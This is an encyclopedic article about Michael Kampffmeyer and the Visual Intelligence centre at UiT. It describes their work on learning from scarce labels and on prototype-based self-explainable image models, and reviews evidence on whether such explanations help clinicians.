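# Michael Kampffmeyer and the Visual Intelligence centre's aims for trustworthy AI

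## What the centre set out to do, and Kampffmeyer's part in it (2020–2021)

Michael Kampffmeyer is a professor of machine learning at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, in Tromsø. Kampffmeyer works on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and mostly on images. This research looks at how to train networks when few of the images are labelled, and how to make it possible to inspect their decisions. Much of it is part of Visual Intelligence, a research centre for image analysis that UiT hosts from 2020 to 2028.

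Kampffmeyer was an associate professor in 2021, when the centre set out its aims in detail. UiT's staff page, *Michael Kampffmeyer*, now lists Kampffmeyer as a professor in the university's Machine Learning Group. Kampffmeyer also has a post at the Norwegian Computing Center (NR), a private non-profit research foundation. NR's record of *Visual Intelligence Research and Innovations*, a talk by Jenssen and Kampffmeyer, gives Kampffmeyer's title at NR as "Professor II", the Norwegian term for a part-time chair.

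Visual Intelligence is a Centre for Research-based Innovation (SFI), where universities work on problems brought by companies and public bodies, and the participants share the cost with the Research Council of Norway. Robert Jenssen, a professor in Kampffmeyer's group, directs it. Visual Intelligence's *Annual Report 2021* lists Anne Solberg of the University of Oslo and Line Eikvil of NR as co-directors. Their institutions are the centre's two research partners beside UiT. Eight user partners supplied images and problems in 2021, including the energy company Equinor, the satellite data provider Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT) and the Cancer Registry of Norway, which runs the country's cancer screening. NR's *Visual Intelligence*, a current description of the centre, adds the oil company Aker BP and no longer includes the aerial survey company Terratec.

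The centre spent 22.8 million kroner in 2021. The Research Council paid 8.2 million of that, the public partners 6.5 million and the companies 2.9 million. UiT and the other research partners covered the rest.

### How a network learns from images, and where it goes wrong

Before training starts, people attach a label to each image: the answer the network should give, such as a diagnosis or the outline of a tumour. The network passes the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic and ends up with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the image. A last step turns the embedding into a score z for each class the network can name, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

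p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here p_k is the share for class k. If y is the class on the label, the penalty for that image is −log p_y. The penalty is about 0.1 when the network gives the right class a share of 90 percent, and about 2.3 when the share is 10 percent. The training program goes through the collection repeatedly, slightly adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the penalty. Nobody gives the program a description of a tumour. When the task is to draw an outline, which specialists call segmentation, the same calculation runs for every pixel, so somebody has to label every pixel.

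That work is slow, and the people who do it are expensive. Norwegian hospitals carry out around 11,000 check-ups on colorectal cancer patients a year, and around 1,400 patients develop tumours in the liver, so there are plenty of scans but few on which a radiologist has traced each tumour.

A second difficulty is domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A scanner at another hospital or a survey from another year is enough to cause it. Penalties computed on the training data do not detect it.

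The formula above also explains why a network can be badly overconfident. The shares always add up to one across the network's classes, whatever the picture. Visual Intelligence gives the example of a landscape photo fed to a system for classifying microscope images. The network will still divide the full hundred percent among the cell types. Training makes this worse, because pushing the scores further apart keeps lowering the penalty even after the network classifies every training image correctly. A user would instead like an uncertainty estimate, a measure of how likely the output is to be wrong.

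Neural networks are also opaque, because the reasons for a decision are spread over a huge number of weights and no one can read them off. A network may give right answers because of a confounder, a feature that correlates with the answer in the training data without being a sign of it. For example, it may rely on a hospital's mark on an X-ray when that hospital treats the sickest patients. Test images from the same hospitals will not expose the mistake. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025) connect explanations with transparency, trust and clinics' willingness to adopt such models.

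### The four research challenges

The centre organised its research around four challenges that roughly match these difficulties, each with a principal investigator.

Kampffmeyer led the first, learning from limited data, with Solberg and Eikvil as co-investigators. It aimed to use images whose labels are few, inconsistent or made for some other purpose. A standard shortcut is to take a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and adjust it to the new task. The centre judged this infeasible for its partners' images, which differ too much statistically from such photographs. At a workshop where the researchers mapped the user partners' needs, most partners called learning from limited data an immediate need, so the centre gave it priority in the early years.

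This led to several lines of work. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones. Self-supervised learning uses no labels and trains a model on a task made from the data itself, such as filling in a hidden part of a picture. Few-shot learning lets a model handle a new class from one or a few labelled examples. The researchers also wanted to adapt models to data that differs from what they were trained on, and to use weak labels, such as the number of tumours a radiologist mentions in a report without marking where they are.

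One of these lines of research produced a result within the year. Changkyu Choi, a doctoral student at UiT, worked with Kampffmeyer and others on recognising fish in echosounder data, the sonar images from research vessels. They trained a single network to classify the labelled patches of sonar image and to cluster all patches by similarity, so that it also learned from the unlabelled ones. Visual Intelligence reported that, on this one kind of data, the network performed about as well with 10 percent of the labels as a network that had all of them. Daniel Trosten, Kampffmeyer and colleagues also studied how to group objects without any labels, using data from several sources. Earlier methods forced the embeddings from the different sources to agree. The team found that this can do harm when one source is noisy, and designed two methods that avoid the problem.

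Solberg led the second challenge, context and dependencies. An ordinary image network builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and can make little use of what an expert knows about boundaries, physics or the order of events. The centre aimed to build in such knowledge, along with data from other sources. For heart ultrasound, the researchers tried a graph convolutional network, which passes information between linked points, to place the marks that cardiologists use to measure the left ventricle. It placed the marks better in relation to one another than the existing method from the manufacturer, GE Vingmed Ultrasound, but the measurements did not become more accurate.

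Fred Godtliebsen of UiT led the third, confidence and uncertainty, which aimed to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data and to quantify the uncertainty in a network's weights and predictions. The researchers wrote that good methods "do not exist" and expected to need a few years. One popular technique, dropout, switches off parts of the network at random and checks how much the answer varies. They did not consider this variation a statistically sound measure of uncertainty, because the technique does not follow the uncertainty from input to output.

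Alexander Binder of the University of Oslo led the fourth challenge, which is called both "explainability and reliability" and "reliability and interpretability". Binder's team aimed for models with built-in robustness to domain shift and to artefacts in the data, and for explanations that would "aid improvement of existing methods". That wording puts developers' needs first, and a doctor deciding whether to believe a particular output needs something rather different from an engineer looking for faults in a model.

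At a meeting in Oslo in October 2021, the user partners asked for ways to judge the quality and uncertainty of an explanation, and for help against confounders. The request about uncertainty concerns heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that counted most towards the output. A heatmap highlights a region whether or not the attribution is sound, so it can mislead in the same way as an overconfident prediction. Early work in this area included a trial on breast cancer images that attached uncertainty to such explanations, and first versions of models that justify a decision by comparison with learned examples.

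Kampffmeyer did not lead the centre's work on explanations in 2021, but is on its list of researchers under both limited data and explainability, and under medicine and marine science among the applications. NR's current description of the centre includes the same four challenges but does not name their leaders, and some researchers have taken on more senior roles since 2021. Kristoffer Wickstrøm, then a doctoral fellow, now heads the Machine Learning Group and is a principal investigator in the centre, according to UiT.

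### What the application areas needed

The centre works in four application areas, of which medicine received the largest share of the money in 2021. The table excludes 3.3 million kroner for coordination and equipment.

| Area | Principal investigator, 2021 | User partners, 2021 | Cost, 2021 (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health | Robert Jenssen (UiT) | GE Vingmed Ultrasound, Cancer Registry, University Hospital of North Norway, Helse Nord IKT (hospital IT) | 8.4 |
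| Marine science | Arnt-Børre Salberg (NR) | Institute of Marine Research | 6.0 |
| Energy | Anders U. Waldeland (NR) | Equinor | 2.4 |
| Earth observation | Andrea Marinoni (UiT) | KSAT, Terratec | 2.7 |

All four areas lacked labels, but their other needs differed, in large part because each area uses a model's output differently.

In medicine, the centre linked explanations and uncertainty estimates specifically to the move into diagnosis. Detecting liver tumours is a diagnostic task, but other medical tasks are not, or not yet. For example, about 250,000 women a year take part in the Norwegian breast screening programme, and one project aimed to catch blurred mammograms while the woman was still in the room. Its main obstacle was that nobody had labelled mammograms for blur. The hospitals and the ultrasound company also wanted models that work reliably across scanners and patient groups,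 which means handling domain shift.

At the Institute of Marine Research, a model classifies sonar echoes by species, scientists use the results to estimate how many fish there are, and the authorities set fishing quotas based on those estimates. A classification error therefore affects people who never see the sonar image, and the centre gave this as the reason why trust, and with it explainability and reliability, matters so much here. The existing practice is not a fully reliable standard, since experts outline the schools of fish by hand and bring their own biases. The work also involves domain shift. The centre trained a detector of seal pups on aerial photographs from surveys between 2007 and 2018 and tested it on a Canadian survey from 2017. The detector worked well, but some images set off many false alarms, and the training data contained far more harp seals than hooded seals.

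In energy, Equinor wanted help reading seismic data, which are three-dimensional images of the rock under the seabed. Geologists have interpreted many of these images, but never to train a network, so the interpretations are incomplete and of unknown quality. Simulated data are too simple. Automatic reading is also most useful in areas that no one has surveyed before, where the geology is likely to differ from the training data. The researchers hoped to make up for some of these problems with geological context, such as the fact that layers of rock continue through space. The stated aims for energy include neither explanations nor uncertainty estimates, although the team working on uncertainty was planning a doctoral project with seismic images.

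In Earth observation, KSAT looks for ships and oil spills in satellite radar images and sells the results in near real time. Guðmundur Jökulsson, its chief architect of processing and analysis, told the centre that the growing volume of data would make manual quality control unsustainable. KSAT therefore wanted full automation with documented quality, traceability and confidence. A trial begun at the company in 2018 had not settled how reliable the results were. The centre called a measure of confidence "of paramount relevance" for ship detection. Without a human check, customers would have only that measure to judge the results by. Terratec had partial automation in mind for updating maps, with operators looking only at difficult cases and skipping thousands of unchanged buildings. This would still work only if the model rarely missed a new building.

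### What "trustworthy" means here

Visual Intelligence wrote in 2021 that the tools for analysing complex images lacked "power and trustworthiness". The centre did not define trustworthiness. The closest it came was a summary of its intended research, which covered explainable models that work with limited training data and give physically plausible decisions, along with measures of reliability and uncertainty. On that reading, trustworthiness consists of several properties, and a model could have some without the others, for example by giving clear explanations but being wrong on every scan from a new hospital.

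The wording of the fourth objective has also changed, from "explainable and reliable predictions" in 2021 to "explainable and trustworthy predictions" in NR's current description, as if "reliable" and "trustworthy" meant the same thing. None of the four objectives had a numerical target, such as an error rate that a partner would accept or a test that an explanation must pass. The partners' needs are therefore a better standard for judging the later work than the word "trustworthy".

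### MedEx

Alongside the centre, Kampffmeyer had their own project, MedEx ("Next generation explainable medical computer vision"), which addressed explanation and scarce labels together from the start. The Research Council funds it through the FRIPRO scheme, which the UiT Machine Learning Group describes as ground-breaking research. The grant was awarded in December 2020, and the local newspaper iTromsø covered it the next month in *UiT-gruppe får millionstøtte for å tolke bilder* ("UiT group gets millions in support to interpret images", 2021). Kampffmeyer heads the project, according to the UiT Machine Learning Group's *Publicity* page, which also mentions synergies with Visual Intelligence. The centre counts MedEx as an associated project, so it has a separate grant but shares people and methods with the centre.

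According to the project summary published by the Research Council of Norway, deep learning had reached the state of the art in tasks such as identifying skin cancer, but hospitals had not widely adopted it. The applicants blamed the shortage of annotated patient data, the limited theoretical understanding of how these models train, and the lack of solutions that people can interpret. They proposed methods that learn from unannotated images, give interpretable results and work across hospitals with different imaging protocols. They planned to test the methods mainly on lung cancer, using PET, MR and CT images, and hoped to detect it early enough for more patients to survive. The second test was to be diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors can screen for in photographs of the back of the eye.

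MedEx thus took on three of the four difficulties: scarce labels, domain shift and opacity. The summary does not list uncertainty estimates among the project's aims. The applicants called the project a "high-risk endeavor", but argued that it was feasible because of the team, its international collaborators and the direct involvement of clinicians.

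## Models that explain a decision by comparison with examples (2021–2024)

The group's work on self-explainable models started from ProtoPNet, an image classifier from Duke University. A self-explainable model's decision procedure also supplies its explanation. ProtoPNet classifies a new image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, learned points in the embedding space that each represent a typical example of a class. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to distinguish 200 bird species.

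### ProtoPNet and the argument for it

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary image network, which turns a photo into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, each with its own embedding of at least 128 numbers. Every species has ten prototypes, and a prototype has as many numbers as a patch embedding. For each prototype, the program finds the closest patch and converts the distance d into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

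The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the score is about 9.2 for a perfect match and 0.7 at a distance of 1. For each species, the last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds up the results. In one example, a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.4 against one of its wing. A user can see both prototypes, the matching parts of the photo and the numbers that go into the total.

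Training has three stages. The program first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, with extra penalties that pull each image towards a prototype of its own species and push it away from those of other species. It then moves each prototype onto the nearest patch of a training image from the same species, so that it can show a real picture for each prototype. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer. Nobody has to mark parts such as heads or wings in the training images. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes, and for two of the six networks it was higher.

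Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's designers, also made the general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that a post-hoc explanation, one computed afterwards for an opaque model, cannot be fully faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, which nobody would then need. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user does not know which cases those are. Heatmaps have the further weakness of showing where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, a photo of a husky, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

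The argument depends on whether an interpretable model can be accurate enough. Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but the best evidence for this comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. For example, a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as a commercial system. For images, Rudin claimed only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. ProtoPNet supports that claim, but most of the model is still a deep network, and people can follow only the last steps, from the embeddings to the decision.

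### When similar embeddings do not look similar

ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches with similar embeddings also look similar to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that patches with similar embeddings can look different, and that patches that look alike can have different embeddings.

In one experiment, they altered bird photos with noise too faint for people to see. The network still named the right species, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. In the other experiment, they applied JPEG compression to the training images of half the species, as might happen when images come from different sources. When they tested the network on photos with and without compression, the similarity scores were much lower for the uncompressed photos,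 even though the two versions look nearly identical. The compression had become a confounder, but this was not apparent from the explanations.

Somebody has to design the noise in the first experiment, so it is mainly a security concern. The second is closer to what happens when a model combines images from several hospitals. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that people easily notice a silly match between birds, but are much less likely to notice one in a medical image. They did not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They found that training on altered images made the models more robust but somewhat less accurate.

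### Tracing a prototype's score back to pixels

Srishti Gautam of UiT led four papers on these models, all with Kampffmeyer as a co-author. Visual Intelligence and the scheme behind MedEx both funded the work, as did other grants.

ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matches by stretching its 7 × 7 grid of scores over the whole photo. The resulting heatmap is coarse, and it can also be misplaced because the embedding of a patch depends on a much larger area than the square it appears to cover. In the first paper, *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) replaced the stretching with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which works backwards through the network's own calculations.

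PRP assigns a prototype's entire similarity score to the best-matching patch. It divides the score among the numbers in the patch's embedding, giving the largest portions to those closest to the corresponding numbers in the prototype. It then works back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a portion. At each layer, every unit divides its portion among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, so inputs that contributed 3 and 1 get three quarters and one quarter.

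In a standard photo collection, 15 to 20 percent of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's heatmap highlighted a corner that contained both grass and the watermark, while PRP assigned the relevance to the watermark's text.

The team also tested whether a developer can repair a model by deleting bad prototypes. They put a yellow square on every stop sign in a set of training images. The trained model recognised all stop signs with the square, but only 6.5 percent of those without it. ProtoPNet's heatmaps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes were causing this. When the team deleted them, accuracy on marked signs fell to 21.6 percent. But when they retrained the last layer, accuracy rose to 88.8 percent, so the other prototypes must have contained information about the square too. In a second model, trained with the square on half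 the stop signs, the PRP maps showed the square in almost all the prototypes.

This weakens one of the main attractions of prototypes, that a developer could look through them and remove the bad ones. The team proposed cleaning the training data instead, by grouping the images according to their PRP maps and removing the group with the square. The best method sorted the images perfectly when half the stop signs had the square, and with 98 percent accuracy when a fifth did. The task was easier than a real one because the team knew that there was a square to find and which class it was in. Gautam and colleagues concluded that self-explaining models were "still very far from achieving the required quality of explanations".

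PRP also blurs Rudin's distinction. The prototypes are part of the decision, but the map of what a prototype responds to comes from a technique developed for post-hoc explanations.

### Hospitals as confounders in chest X-rays

The second paper, *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2022), applied PRP to a medical problem and was accepted at the biomedical imaging conference ISBI 2022. Gautam and colleagues treated two large public collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, as two hospitals. From each, they selected 1,099 training images with pneumonia and 1,099 without.

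They combined these into 11 training sets of equal size. In the first set, all the pneumonia images came from hospital 2 and all the others from hospital 1. The mix shifted by ten percentage points from each set to the next, until the last set reversed the first. Half the images in every set showed pneumonia, so only the link between hospital and diagnosis varied.

The team then tested each of the 11 models on three sets of images. In the first, all the pneumonia images came from hospital 1 and all the others from hospital 2. The second reversed this, and the third was balanced. A model that only recognises the hospital would score 100 percent on one of the lopsided sets, 0 on the other and 50 on the balanced one. The models with the most extreme training sets came very close to these scores. The best score on the balanced set was 63.9 percent, by the model with balanced training data, and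 even a slight imbalance in that data lowered the score significantly. When the team repeated the experiment with the easier task of telling normal from abnormal X-rays, the effect was weaker and the best score was 73.0 percent.

The PRP maps showed that the models recognised the hospital by the text printed on the images. They began doing this once the mix reached 60 to 40. With balanced data the models relied less on the text, but some prototypes still responded to medical equipment. One prototype for "no pneumonia" responded to chest tubes, so the lack of a tube could count as a sign of pneumonia.

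To check each map, the team replaced the half of the pixels that the map rated least relevant with random values and measured how far the similarity scores fell. With PRP, the average fall was 10 to 13 percent for the two most extreme models, but 48 percent for the balanced one. PRP was therefore much better at locating printed text than at locating whatever the balanced model used to detect pneumonia, which is what a radiologist would want to see. The study is good evidence that PRP can help a developer find a confounder. The team advised balancing the diagnoses across hospitals before training.

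### ProtoVAE and its definition of "trustworthy"

ProtoPNet's prototypes have to be patches of real training images. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) dropped this restriction in *ProtoVAE*. Their prototypes represent whole images and can be anywhere in the embedding space. A second network, called a decoder, turns them into images. Chen and colleagues had avoided decoders in ProtoPNet because an earlier model with one had failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photos.

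The encoder turns an image x into a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the embedding, and the program draws a random point from that distribution. The decoder tries to rebuild the image from this point. Meanwhile, the program computes the point's similarity to every prototype with ProtoPNet's formula, and a single layer of weights turns the scores into a decision. The training program minimises the sum of three penalties:

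- L_pred is the usual penalty for giving the right class too small a share.
- L_orth = Σ_k ‖Φ_kᵀΦ_k − I‖², where the columns of Φ_k are the prototypes of class k minus their average, and I is the identity matrix. It falls as the prototypes of a class point in different directions, which keeps them from collapsing into one.
- L_VAE = ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ_j w_j · D(N(μ, σ), N(φ_j, 1)) for a single image. The first part compares the image with the rebuilt version x̂. The second uses D, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to pull the embedding towards the prototypes φ_j of its own class. The weight w_j is larger for the prototypes it already resembles.

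The full model classified 99.4 percent of handwritten digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 58.8 percent when the team removed the pull towards the prototypes, but was 98.9 percent when they also removed L_orth. Spreading the prototypes out therefore lowers accuracy unless something also keeps them near the data.

The paper sets three requirements for a self-explainable model. A model is *transparent* if it uses its prototypes to make decisions, without an opaque model in between, and if people can view the prototypes as images. It is *diverse* if the prototypes hold non-overlapping information. It is *trustworthy* if it is as accurate as the closest opaque model, and if its explanations are similar for similar images and reflect the actual contributions of the input features.

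This definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning. A doctor who trusts a system relies on it when treating a particular patient, but a model can meet the paper's definition and still be wrong often, as long as the comparable opaque model is wrong equally often. The definition also leaves out uncertainty estimates and performance at a new hospital, both of which the centre's partners had asked for. The paper calls for a thorough inspection of the prototypes before anyone uses the model where safety is at stake.

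The team tested ProtoVAE on five collections of small images, such as digits, clothes and sketches. It was more accurate than the opaque version on four and almost as accurate on the fifth, at 92.2 percent against 92.3. The pictures of the prototypes were blurry for photos of animals and vehicles.

### KMEx: prototypes without retraining

ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE both need special training. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, proposed a way to convert a network that somebody has already trained. The method, KMEx (K-Means Explainer), leaves the encoder as it is and has two steps:

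1. For each class, run k-means on the embeddings of the training images. This standard method picks a few starting points, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until nothing changes. The final points are the prototypes.
2. Discard the old classifier. Give each new image the class of the nearest prototype, and show the training image closest to that prototype as the explanation.

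In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers instead of the usual several hundred. The training set has six images of tumours and four of healthy tissue. Each class has two prototypes, and the new image's embedding is (1, 4).

| Prototype | Training embeddings it averages | Distance from (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour A: (1, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 2) | 3.00 |
| Tumour B: (10, 1) | (9, 0), (9, 2), (12, 1) | 9.49 |
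| Healthy A: (5, 4) | (4, 4), (6, 4) | 4.00 |
| Healthy B: (5, 8) | (5, 7), (5, 9) | 5.66 |

Tumour A is nearest, so the answer is "tumour", and the user sees the training image at (0, 1). With only one prototype per class, at (5.5, 1) and (5, 6), the distances would be 5.41 and 4.47 and the answer would be "healthy". The number of prototypes can therefore change the answer, and a person has to choose it in advance. An explanation can also hide how close the decision was. The tumour image shown to the user is 3.16 away from the new image, while the healthy image at (4, 4) is 3.00 away.

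The team tested KMEx on seven collections of images, none of them medical. Its accuracy was never more than 0.3 percentage points below that of the original network. On a collection of celebrity faces, training KMEx took about 66 minutes, compared with nearly six hours for ProtoPNet and more than twelve for ProtoVAE.

The accuracy of the older models depended heavily on the set-up. The ProtoVAE paper used small encoders for its main comparison, while the KMEx paper gave ProtoPNet a much larger encoder pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in percent.

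| Model | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), ProtoVAE paper | CIFAR-10, KMEx paper | Sketches (QuickDraw), ProtoVAE paper | QuickDraw, KMEx paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 83.9 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 67.8 | 84.9 | 58.7 | 87.8 |
| ProtoVAE | 84.6 | 83.0 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| KMEx | – | 85.3 | – | 86.6 |

ProtoVAE's large lead over ProtoPNet in the first paper disappeared in the second, so it says little about which design is better.

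Gautam and colleagues also proposed measures for the three requirements. For transparency, they counted "ghosted" prototypes, which are not the closest prototype to any training image. In ProtoPNet, 61 percent of the prototypes for handwritten digits were ghosted, while KMEx had none on any dataset. This comparison somewhat favours KMEx, because ProtoPNet adds up the scores of all its prototypes, so even a ghosted one can affect the result.

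KMEx's heatmaps were also the most similar to those of the original network, as expected, since both use the same encoder. KMEx scored best on diversity on most of the datasets, but the score is calculated with each model's own similarity measure. KMEx did not make the explanations more robust. To test robustness, as part of trustworthiness, the team gradually replaced the least relevant pixels with noise and tracked the model's confidence in its answer, which should stay high if the map is right. ProtoVAE, which largely the same team had earlier presented in a paper with "trustworthy" in its title, did best on faces, but on handwritten digits its maps did worse than removing pixels at random.

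### What a matching example leaves out

In all these models, the encoder stays opaque. A user can see that the network places an image close to a prototype, but not why. Two scans might be close because of a tumour's shape, the brightness of the image or the make of the scanner. KMEx is especially vulnerable to this problem because converting a network leaves its embeddings unchanged, even if the network learned to recognise hospitals. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses the problem by explaining the prototypes themselves.

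Inspecting the prototypes can help, but it is laborious. For *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), researchers added confounding patches to bird photos, trained a ProtoPNet on them and looked through its 1,509 prototypes. They found 27 that were clearly about the patches.

A faithful prototype may also mean little to a doctor, and the measures in the four papers cannot test this because they do not involve people. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists further automatic measures and HIVE, a framework for testing explanations on people. Several teams have since run user studies of their own prototype models, with mixed results.

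*EPIC* (2025) also adds prototypes to networks that are already trained. In one experiment, its explanations made people more confident in correct predictions, but people had trouble recognising incorrect ones, as in earlier studies of other explanation methods. In a second experiment, participants saw explanations for the model's two leading classes and did better than chance at guessing which one it had chosen. People can thus learn something about how a model decides without being able to tell when it is wrong, which is the more important ability for a doctor.

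*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied a program that drives a car in a racing game, had more encouraging results. It compared prototypes with no explanation, using two groups of 25 people. The prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures without raising their overall confidence in it. Both results would be desirable in a hospital, but they may not carry over, because most people can see when a car is about to leave the road without needing an explanation.

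*DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people recruited online to pick which of four regions in a new image matched a prototype. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which deals with electrocardiograms, asked participants whether a prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether the match was convincing. A match can be convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong, so the answers do not show whether prototypes help people catch mistakes. *Tell me why* (2025) checked whether a person would see the image parts behind each prototype as belonging together, and found that one prototype matched birds' breasts every time. The paper says that judging such a model for clinical use would take a complex user study that accounts for how clinicians work.

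## Kampffmeyer's public case for AI that explains itself (2024–2025)

In 2024 Kampffmeyer gave a public webinar on AI in health care. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's announcement of the talk, *Artificial intelligce that explains how it thinks*, lists four reasons to want AI models that explain their answers: explanations increase trust, make it possible to use AI on harder problems, lead to new insights and help to improve the models. The e-health centre wrote that AI should support the decisions of health professionals, who should be able to check its answers. Its example is a model that marks where it has found pneumonia or a broken bone on an X-ray, so that a doctor can examine the same areas. Kampffmeyer was also going to explain how to discover that a dataset does not represent the problem it is supposed to help solve.

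The organiser wrote the announcement before the talk, so the four reasons may not be in Kampffmeyer's words. His own material from the same year is more cautious. In the abstract for *Towards Self-explainable Deep Learning Models*, his April talk in Saudi Arabia, he calls the lack of transparency a significant barrier to using deep learning where safety is critical. He writes that the purpose of explanations is "to increase trustworthiness". That is a different aim from increasing trust, since people can trust a model that does not deserve it.

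In October, Kampffmeyer gave a keynote titled *From Post-hoc Explainability to Self-Explainable Models* at a workshop of the medical imaging conference MICCAI. It opened with an X-ray that a model had classified as pneumonia and the question "But why?" Kampffmeyer answered with the group's chest X-ray study, in which the model had learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Kampffmeyer gave three arguments for self-explainable models: they are interpretable by design, their explanations are faithful to the computation, and they can convey more than which parts of the image the model uses. This is close to the position of Rudin, whom the slides cite. But much of the keynote covered the post-hoc methods that she rejected for high-stakes decisions, and Kampffmeyer ended by hoping to combine the "best of both worlds".

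### Do explanations help doctors?

More trust helps only if doctors come to trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argued that current methods cannot assure a doctor that the model is right about an individual patient. In their example, even if a heatmap for a chest X-ray with pneumonia highlights the right part of the lung, the doctor cannot tell whether the model responded to the cloudy tissue or to a texture from the scanner. People then tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough testing in varied groups of patients. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

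The objection affects the two examples in the webinar announcement differently. If a model marks a spot on a bone, a doctor can often see whether there is a fracture, and it hardly matters why the model marked it. Pneumonia is harder to confirm by looking, because other conditions can cause similar shadows. In both cases, the marks cover only what the model found, so a doctor who checks only the marked areas will also miss anything the model missed.

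A more general version of the objection is that every explanation leaves something out. In *Intelligence explained*, published by Havtil, the Norwegian regulator for safety in the oil industry, the AI researcher Inga Strümke compares explaining a complicated model in simple terms to drawing a cube as a square. Somebody has to decide which information to drop. Simplified explanations can still be useful, as a doctor's explanation to a patient is, but the right simplification depends on what the listener has to decide. The slides for *Hvordan forklarer vi kunstig intelligens?* ("How do we explain artificial intelligence?", 2024) list two related pitfalls. People may not know what kind of explanation they want, and they may not understand what kind a method gives them.

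Several teams have tested explanations on doctors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure, using descriptions that included chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

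The team also showed the clinicians predictions with a deliberate bias, such as a diagnosis of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is a serious problem for the idea of double-checking, because the biased model still misled clinicians who had an explanation in front of them.

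Kampffmeyer's group has not worked mainly on heatmaps. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, explained either by marked regions or by prototypes. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw marked regions made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw prototypes. But they were also quicker to trust the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Prototypes may therefore make doctors a little less hasty, though doctors may also benefit less from correct advice. The experiment compared the two kinds of explanation only with each other, so it does not show whether either is better than none.

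Results on skin cancer are somewhat more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) explained the model's answers in terms that dermatologists use. The explanations increased the doctors' confidence and their trust in the AI, but did not make them more accurate than the same kind of AI help without explanations. In a 2025 follow-up, Chanda and other colleagues tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Explanations improved their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations.

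So explanations can increase trust, as claimed in the announcement. There is much less evidence that they help doctors notice wrong answers, which was also the weak point in the *EPIC* experiment with prototypes. Better explanations might help, and the 2025 result is a reason not to rule that out, but a hospital should not count on it without testing its own model with its own doctors.

### Harder problems

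An explanation does not make a network more capable, so "harder problems" most plausibly means problems where a mistake does more harm. The claim about safety-critical use in Kampffmeyer's April 2024 abstract supports this reading. But opacity is only one of several barriers, as the applicants for MedEx had also argued. In UiT's *250 researchers at the world's northernmost conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kampffmeyer said that large gaps remained between the development of AI methods and their use in industry.

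The Norwegian Computing Center's list of publications and talks, *Michael C Kampffmeyer*, includes an example from outside medicine. In 2023 Olesen, Boubekki, Kampffmeyer and others published a method to help operators who monitor ship traffic find ships that behave abnormally. The program groups past voyages, first by where the ships were and then by how they moved. When it flags a ship, it also shows the operator the most similar known behaviours. The method again explains its results by comparison with examples, but it does not use a deep network.

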